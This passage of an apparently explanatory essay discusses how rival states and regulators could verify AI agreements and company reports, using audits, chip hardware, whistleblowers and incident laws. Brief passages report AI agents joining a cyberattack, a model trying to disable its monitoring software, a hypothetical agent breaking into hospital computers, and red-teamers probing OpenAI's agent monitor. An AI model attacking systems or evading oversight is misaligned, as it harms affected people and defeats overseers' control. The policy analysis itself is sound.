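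Outside investigators can provide part of that check. OpenAI allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In July the company had said that several models were involved. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which gave regulators a much clearer idea of its scale. But the investigation was voluntary, and a company with more to hide could refuse one.

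Public disclosure can also harm security. On 18 September a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without the government's agreement. Publicity before 15 September, while the portal was still open, could have led attackers to it. The danger was smaller once the portal was offline, although technicians were still fixing its code and checking its logs.

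These risks are a reason to delay telling the public, but not the agency that has to fix the flaw. A private email to Services Australia on 12 August would not have helped attackers unless it leaked.

Early reports can still waste an agency's time. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he named three other government websites that OpenAI's agents might have interacted with. Marles then said those interactions appeared entirely normal and had involved only public information. If companies report every suspicious event before they understand it, agencies will need more people to sort serious reports from harmless ones. Services Australia took five days to confirm a single report, even though OpenAI had told it what the flaw was.

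## How could rival states check each other without exposing their secrets?

If an American inspector could read the software in every Chinese drone, she would learn whether a person has to approve each strike. She would also learn how the drones recognise tanks, which would help the American army hide its tanks from them. China might therefore refuse the inspection even if a person did approve every strike.

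### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. They argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors may see other things an enemy could use. Fear of cheating can't explain this rarity by itself, they argue, because an honest state could otherwise let the other side look.

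A deal must give inspectors a good enough chance of detecting violations that states don't expect to gain from cheating. It must also keep inspectors from learning so much that their own government would do better by breaking the deal and exploiting what they saw.

In the drone example, a cost of caution (*c*) of 1.2 puts both militaries in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual caution gives each of them 2.8. A military that secretly deploys early gets 3 if its rival doesn't notice, but only 2 if the rival finds out in time to do the same. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection, *d*, satisfies

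*d* ≥ (T − R + *c*) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, *d* must be at least 20 percent. If inspections also teach each side how to beat the other's drones, openly breaking the deal brings more than the usual 2.

| Inspections | Chance of detecting early deployment | Payoff from openly breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|
| None, only satellites and spies | 10% | 2 |
| Announced visits to drone factories | 30% | 2.4 |
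| Visits to any base at any time | 90% | 3.2 |

Announced visits meet both requirements at *c* = 1.2. But if *c* rises to 1.7, mutual caution yields only 2.3, and deterring cheating requires a 70 percent chance of detection. Announced visits then fall short of that chance and also reveal too much, while visits to any base reveal even more. No deal is possible, although both militaries would still prefer mutual caution to both deploying early.

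Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except violations, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect either, because each side would have something to lose if the deal ended.

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. UN inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving inspectors what they asked for would endanger the regime.

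American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons programmes, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. Their argument assumes Washington would have settled for disarmament, even though it also wanted Saddam gone.

The same problem nearly prevented the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised their own side couldn't accept them. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments signed, although American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some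 violations.

### Two properties that make a technology hard to control

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to two properties. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Inspectors have to look more closely if the two look alike. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors will see many things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

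| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many other uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

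West Germany shows why intrusive inspections can be acceptable for nuclear technology. In 1967 its officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its reactors. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft, and inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, giving it less reason to attack.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s its missiles sat in underground silos and its space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. Military drones were distinctive at first, but cheap civilian models later came to resemble many of them.

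Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and judged that 23 of them strongly supported their theory. Only five episodes fall in the worst group, which they call the dead zone. The one agreement in that group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

Rival states will probably find it hard to inspect each other's military AI without exposing secrets. What a system does may be visible only in its code, and that code could reveal a great deal about other weapons and commercial products. One proposal is for states to regulate what others can see AI systems do, instead of who may have them, but then nobody would detect a violation until the damage was done.

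### Three things a state might want checked

That forecast treats AI as a single technology, but some uses leave much clearer traces than others. A state might want to check how a rival trains large models, how it uses them at scale in data centres, or how much control people have over its weapons.

| | Training a large model | Large-scale use in data centres | Human control of a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
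| **Physical trace** | Thousands of AI chips working for months | Thousands of AI chips answering requests | Little or none |
| **How fast it can change** | Weeks or months | Hours or days | Seconds |
| **What a full check could expose** | Training methods, data and the model | The model and its users' data | Targeting software, tactics and radio links |

Training a model is the easiest activity to detect because it needs so much specialised equipment. Large-scale use needs the same equipment, but a finished model can run in many places, so inspectors would have to locate every copy and check what each data centre was doing with it.

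Human control of a weapon is the hardest thing to check, because a software update can remove or restore the step that requires a person's approval. If an inspector needed 20 minutes per drone, checking 10,000 drones would take more than 3,300 hours, and an update the night after the inspection ended could make the result worthless. A military could also keep the approval step in peacetime and remove it on the first day of a war.

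Reading a rival's targeting software wouldn't be enough to show whether humans control its strikes, because that also depends on how long officers have to check each target. A military could keep sealed records of every approval and open some of them after a disputed strike. The records would show how long officers took, but they might also reveal how the unit finds its targets, and they would be opened too late to prevent the strike.

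The American account of the Shenzhen talks is about human control of major military operations, which is the hardest thing to verify. Most verification proposals focus on data centres.

### Six layers of checks on data centres

Drawing partly on 18 expert interviews, the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips over several months. The state would first declare what its chips were doing, and the other side would then look for evidence that the declaration was false or incomplete.

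| Layer | What it measures | What could stay secret | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Traces of each chip's work | Models, data and code, if the analysis is confidential | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data the chips exchange | The same | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
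| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and similar signals | Most models and data, apart from samples for re-running | Needs new sensors, secure computers and further research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Matters outside a narrow set of permitted reports | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Matters outside the questions | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
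| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Only what the state manages to hide | Already in use, but hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

Each layer must check four things: whether the declared models and their outputs came from the work the state described, whether they meet the agreed rules, what the remaining chips in known data centres were doing, and whether the state has any hidden data centres. A state that cheats will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If a layer would catch the other three kinds of violation 90 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, a cheating state will build one and face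 only a 30 percent chance of being caught.

Inspectors can answer the question about the remaining chips by adding up computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how 95 percent of them were used, about 1.1 million remain, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But five such data centres would have 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours between them, which is enough if a developer can spread one training run over several sites.

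These checks leave out small uses of AI because covering them could mean inspecting ordinary companies' computers and even people's homes. A drone's software usually runs on a small computer, so inspectors could account for every large data centre without learning anything about human control of drones.

### What could start now, and what would take years

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) looks at how states could locate AI chips, rule out large training runs and make sure safety tests use the right model. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, if governments would allow them.

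Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would learn where the chips were without seeing the models. Future chips could prove their approximate location by answering signals from servers in known places. A chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and the main difficulty is protecting that key from a hostile government.

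Inspectors could rule out a large training run at a data centre by repeating part of its declared work on a computer that both sides trust. If 5 percent of the declared work were false, repeating 60 randomly chosen pieces would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. Everything else could stay secret. But no such computer exists, and building one that both Washington and Beijing accept would be hard.

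Another option is to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it couldn't efficiently join a training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the site, but they wouldn't need to see the code. Setting such a limit probably requires only minor changes to existing technology.

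Rival states could run safety tests in a secure area inside a chip, using code that both sides had approved. This would keep each side's secrets hidden from the other. The secure area could also confirm that the tested model was the same one the state was using. Simple versions may be available soon, but existing chips may not resist attacks by a powerful state. Even a perfectly secure test is only as good as its questions, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is at an early stage.

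They say the vast majority of their mechanisms need years of research before they can be used. Governments that want them during a future crisis would have to fund that research before the crisis starts.

### Chips that prove or enforce compliance

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could sign a statement that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

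In principle, a neutral organisation could see everything and report only violations, but states may fear that its inspectors are biased or are spies, as Iraq did. An inspection device is meant to avoid this problem. Because its makers could still design it to favour one side, both sides would have to inspect its design and watch its production.

The processor could also enforce rules, such as stopping a large training run unless several governments had approved it, or blocking any chip that hadn't installed an update in the past three months. Enforcement would help when a state isn't deterred by the threat of punishment. But whoever controlled the updates might be able to shut down another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement.

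Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically possible, although early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

The device could help keep a civilian model out of weapons by allowing it to run only on approved chips in known data centres. Petrie and colleagues also consider putting such devices in drones to prove what limits their software contains. But they think it would be very difficult to stop a military from replacing the device once a war began. The other side can inspect the seals in a data centre repeatedly, but it may never get to inspect a drone that has been sent to the front.

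### What 2026 added

In their position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why nuclear verification is a poor model for AI. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which was banned. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could check the result against an objective standard.

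No measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Some researchers are trying to translate the inner workings of AI models into concepts that people understand, but their results don't yet convince all experts. Even convincing results might reveal how a drone chooses targets without showing whether an officer has to approve them.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control specialists on new tools. They doubt that the time is right for formal limits, because governments are still deciding how to use military AI and the technology may change during negotiations. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals about military research without agreeing to limit it.

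The political opportunity for an agreement may also be brief. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Nobody can time these changes to suit a research programme, which strengthens the case for building verification tools early.

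### Signals that need no inspectors

A state can give some evidence of its intentions without letting inspectors in. In Kydd's theory of reassurance, this requires a costly signal, a step that a hostile state would find too risky or expensive. In December 1988, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Western governments could watch the tanks leave, and a government planning to attack would have wanted to keep them there.

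Suppose a military is 75 percent sure that its rival is cautious, but needs to be 83 percent sure before it will be cautious too. A cautious rival would take some visible step 60 percent of the time, and a reckless one only 20 percent. Seeing the step should raise the military's confidence to 90 percent, while not seeing it should lower that confidence to 60 percent.

For drones, the step must be visible and make early deployment harder or less rewarding. A military could keep its drones too far from a disputed border to attack without warning. It could also buy more drones with fibre-optic cables, which let pilots keep control despite jamming, and train more officers to approve strikes. Neither the cables nor the training proves that people will stay in control, but a government that planned to remove human control would have less reason to pay for either.

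A signal shouldn't leave the sender defenceless. The United States could move its drones back from the Taiwan Strait and return them within days if China didn't respond. Scrapping them would send a stronger signal, but the United States couldn't quickly replace them if it had misjudged China.

Spies and satellites can make a state's visible restraint more convincing. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because governments expected to hear about any extra battleships. The same methods may reveal a new data centre, but not what its chips are doing. They also work better against open societies. Chinese analysts can read American budget debates and court rulings, but American analysts have fewer such sources on China, so the United States may find it easier to send China a believable signal of restraint than to receive one.

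### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have proposed a bargain in which the state leading a race shares some of its technology, and the laggard agrees in return not to take dangerous risks to catch up.

In the earlier example, a laggard that rushed had a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it considers defeat half as bad as a disaster, its expected harm is 0.5 if it waits and 0.4 if it rushes, so it rushes. But if the leader agrees to share benefits only if the laggard waits, and shares enough to make defeat a fifth less harmful, the laggard does just as well by waiting. The leader gains if the laggard waits, because it avoids a 10 percent risk of disaster and a 30 percent risk of losing.

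The laggard might accept the technology and rush anyway. If what it learns raises its chance of winning to 50 percent, its expected harm from rushing falls to 0.3. The leader would then have to reduce the harm of defeat by 40 percent to persuade the laggard to wait.

The leader could reduce this danger by letting other states use a model without showing them how to build it. With the sealed devices that Petrie and colleagues propose, a lagging state could run the model on its own chips but couldn't copy or change it. The access could be permanent, so the leader couldn't withdraw it once that state had fallen too far behind to catch up. But each side would still need evidence that the other was keeping to the agreement.

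### Can partial evidence be enough?

Sceptics can argue that these checks will come too late, because most of the technical tools need years of work and AI may change faster than governments can negotiate. For weapons, an ordinary software update may be able to defeat any possible check.

Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to respond seriously to violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If a check detects 60 percent of violations but the government responds to only half of those, a cheater has a 30 percent chance of facing consequences. In the drone example, that would deter cheating at *c* = 1.2 but not at *c* = 1.5, where deterrence requires at least a 50 percent chance.

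False alarms are also a problem. If a monthly check wrongly accuses an honest state 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 46 percent. Governments may then start ignoring alarms, or an honest state may decide it gains nothing by following the rules.

But an imperfect check can change a decision. A military with *c* = 0.5 needs to be 83 percent sure that its rival is cautious. If a check that never gives false alarms finds no violation, the military should become more confident. How good the check has to be depends on how confident the military was before.

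| Confidence before the check | Share of violations the check must detect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% |

Several weak checks can combine into a strong one. Three independent checks that each detect 30 percent of violations will together detect about 66 percent, which is enough for a military that starts out 70 percent confident. But if the same deception would defeat all three, they are no more effective than one.

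This reply is more convincing for data centres than for weapons. To check large training runs, states could combine chip counts, power measurements and staff interviews. To check that humans control drones, a rival might have to rely on watching exercises, counting the officers who approve strikes and listening for radio traffic between them and the drones. If these methods together detected 30 percent of violations, a military that found none would hold off on deploying early only if it was already at least 78 percent sure that its rival was complying.

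## What makes a company's reports to its regulator believable?

A regulator that doubts a company's reports can ask an outside auditor to check them. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the regulator has reason to doubt the auditor too.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times and measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably making up some readings.

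In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They applied it in 2009 and 2010 to about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

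Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some factories audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a report that a pollutant was within its limit was false about one time in three under the old rules and about one time in 12 under the new ones.

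Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more pollution under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so factories slightly over a limit had less reason to change. Honest reporting seems to have reduced pollution mainly where factories expected punishment.

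Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency if factories did the hiring. The results convinced the regulator to approve random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for the whole scheme in 2012. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the changes took effect in January 2015.

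### What carries over to AI

Some claims about AI are as easy to check as a chimney reading, which a second engineer can repeat with the same instrument. If a company reports that its model refuses 97 of 100 requests for help with a weapon, another team can send the same requests to the same version of the model. If the second team repeats a random 20 percent of an auditor's tests, an auditor who hides one bad result has a 20 percent chance of being caught, and one who hides five has a 67 percent chance. The company would have to keep the version it tested, because it may have changed the model by the time the second team arrives.

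Other claims are judgements that nobody can settle by repeating a measurement. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample, the framing and the detail of the questions were too weak to reveal much about the overall risk. The two organisations disagreed about what the evidence meant, and AI has no legal limit, like the one for smoke, that could settle the disagreement.

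Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that only a few hundred people work full time at the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of these organisations cover a single subject, so a random draw could send specialists in biological weapons to look for deceptive behaviour. A regulator could draw only from the organisations qualified for each subject, but sometimes there might be just two or three of them.

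Auditors can be paid from a common pool even if there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a levy on the industry, a fund run by the regulator, or payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. They don't recommend one over the others because there is little evidence on how well each works. They estimate that a fairly thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, which a large developer could easily afford.

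### How much can an audit rule out?

An auditor who tests a model for three weeks and one who reads a company's internal records for a year may both report finding no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much to trust such a finding.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could catch | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
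|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months to test one system, plus the company's own statements | Glaring gaps, and dangers that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
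| 3 | Years of access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Constant checks by several independent teams, including surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even about small training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, a company that ran 200 tests could probably fool an auditor by showing only ten that passed. At level 2, the auditor could compare those ten with the company's logs.

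In January 2026 the best audits of AI companies reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum and want the leading companies to move to level 2 soon. They think level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with large investments. Level 4 is for cases where nobody can assume good faith, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

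Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they could gain from a demand for more audits. But their proposal makes it harder for an auditor to oversell a short visit.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

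Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

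OpenAI then reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive source code, training data and versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Their access is more limited than Altman's promise suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, but that the company can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

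Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. Those messages matter because they show what employees thought before they expected an outsider to read them, whereas a company can prepare its documents for an auditor. OpenAI replied that such evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

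METR's access at Anthropic looks like level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, with some features of level 3. Apollo's access at OpenAI goes beyond level 1, but a company that chooses both the witnesses and some of the documents could still hide a problem.

Even with limited access, outside researchers can find faults they would miss without it. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

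The most serious objection to these arrangements is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator who needs access to the next model may soften its criticism of the current one. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The evidence so far is mildly encouraging, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access in October after METR publicly criticised its risk report in May. But one case can't show how a company would react to a finding that delayed a major release.

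Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic is paying the consulting company to evaluate it and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, so the arrangement is more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

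All of this is voluntary, and so is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits, including checks by outside auditors. OpenAI says its new assessments support that promise. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he points out that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's stronger pledge. A company that ends the arrangement after an auditor finds a fault would break its promise without breaking any law. The accord may still discourage this, because a company that has publicly promised an audit has to explain why it stopped one.

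### Confidential reporting in aviation

Auditors see only part of what goes wrong, so a regulator also needs people to report problems. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, set up a safety reporting programme. It decided that people would report more freely to another agency, so the reports go to NASA.

NASA strips reports of anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the sender's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then passes urgent warnings to the FAA and publishes what it has learned. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the FAA will not ask NASA for identities or use the reports to punish anyone. The promise does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities with names attached.

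The FAA may still learn about a violation in another way, such as from an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
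- The pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and the FAA has a 5 percent chance of finding out. If a suspension would cost $20,000 in lost pay, a report that takes an hour to write saves the pilot $1,000 on average. Because the programme ensures that pilots lose almost nothing by reporting, it meets Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting even when the chance of discovery is small.

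Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that build the most capable models, and a description of what a model did may be enough to identify its maker. A neutral body could still collect reports of near misses and tell other companies about a fault without naming the company that reported it. Competitors might guess which company it was, but the regulator would have promised not to use the report against it.

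Critics worry that safe harbours, the rules that protect people who report, excuse misconduct. The FAA addresses much of this concern for pilots by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders, but its conditions would need changes for companies. If a manager skips a required test to release a model sooner and an agent then breaks into a hospital's computers, the company may not have intended the break-in, but the manager chose to skip the test. A regulator could waive the penalty for the break-in and keep the one for skipping the test. People harmed by the break-in should still be able to sue.

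The time limit would also matter. Under a 10-day rule, OpenAI's late report of the Medicare breach would not have earned it any protection.

### Protecting employees who speak up

A company's employees can report what its managers want to hide. Suppose each person who knows about a concealed fault has a 2 percent chance of telling the regulator, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that the regulator hears about it is about 10 percent. If 50 know, it is 64 percent. Protecting whistleblowers makes each person more likely to report, which makes it riskier for a company to hide something, especially if many employees had to help.

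California's AI law bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have to rely on general employment law for protection.

Employees could talk to embedded evaluators instead of going to the government. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without the company's advance approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial conversation. That would discourage employees from reporting a manager. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to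 more people.

### The enforcement pyramid

How a regulator responds to a believable report will influence whether the company reports again. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended a pyramid of responses. At the bottom, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to fix the problem. If the company cheats or refuses, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of the company's licence. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

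The idea builds on Scholz's repeated game between agency and firm, to which Ayres and Braithwaite added a range of penalties. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a company is unlikely to use it over a late report, and the company knows this. If the regulator also has milder penalties, it can make threats that it would carry out.

The regulator could begin by agreeing on a repair and a date for new tests with the company whose model tried to switch off its monitoring software. If the company missed the date, the regulator would issue a formal warning. If the company then submitted false results, the regulator could stop it from releasing its next model. If hiding the fault saved the company $50 million, California's maximum fine would not deter it. But the prospect of losing $200 million from a ban on new releases would deter it if the company thought the ban was at least 25 percent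 likely.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried about capture, in which a regulator becomes too friendly with a company it oversees. They wanted a public-interest group to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the negotiations, so that it could see if this happened. An independent evaluator with the right to publish could play part of this role in AI.

Their case for the pyramid rests on game theory and studies of particular industries, not on a randomised trial like the one in Gujarat. Starting with persuasion is a poor choice when delay could cause irreversible harm. A regulator can negotiate about an incomplete report, but it should be able to stop an agent that is attacking a power grid before discussing who is at fault.

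Chris Parker of the University of Virginia compares AI to product recalls, in which companies often discover defects that customers can't see. According to Buie-Moltz, Parker thinks companies need reasons to disclose defects and must also expect consequences if they don't. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The suit may lead other companies to take more care, but it may also make them afraid to write down what went wrong.

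### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. Fischer and Presta compare what triggers a report under each law and when it is due.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | "Critical safety incident", mainly one that causes death, injury or catastrophic harm | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | "Serious incident", such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property |
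| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Recipient** | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | – | The EU's AI Office |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records requests | – | – | Officials must protect trade secrets |
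| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | – | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

The differences between the deadlines matter less than they seem to, because few incidents trigger them. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so even a 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied to it.

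California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company that catches its model trying to switch off monitoring software may therefore not have to report it, although a regulator would want that early warning.

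It is also unclear whether European law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

Audit requirements are weaker still. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to have an audit. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice must undergo independent evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed it by January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

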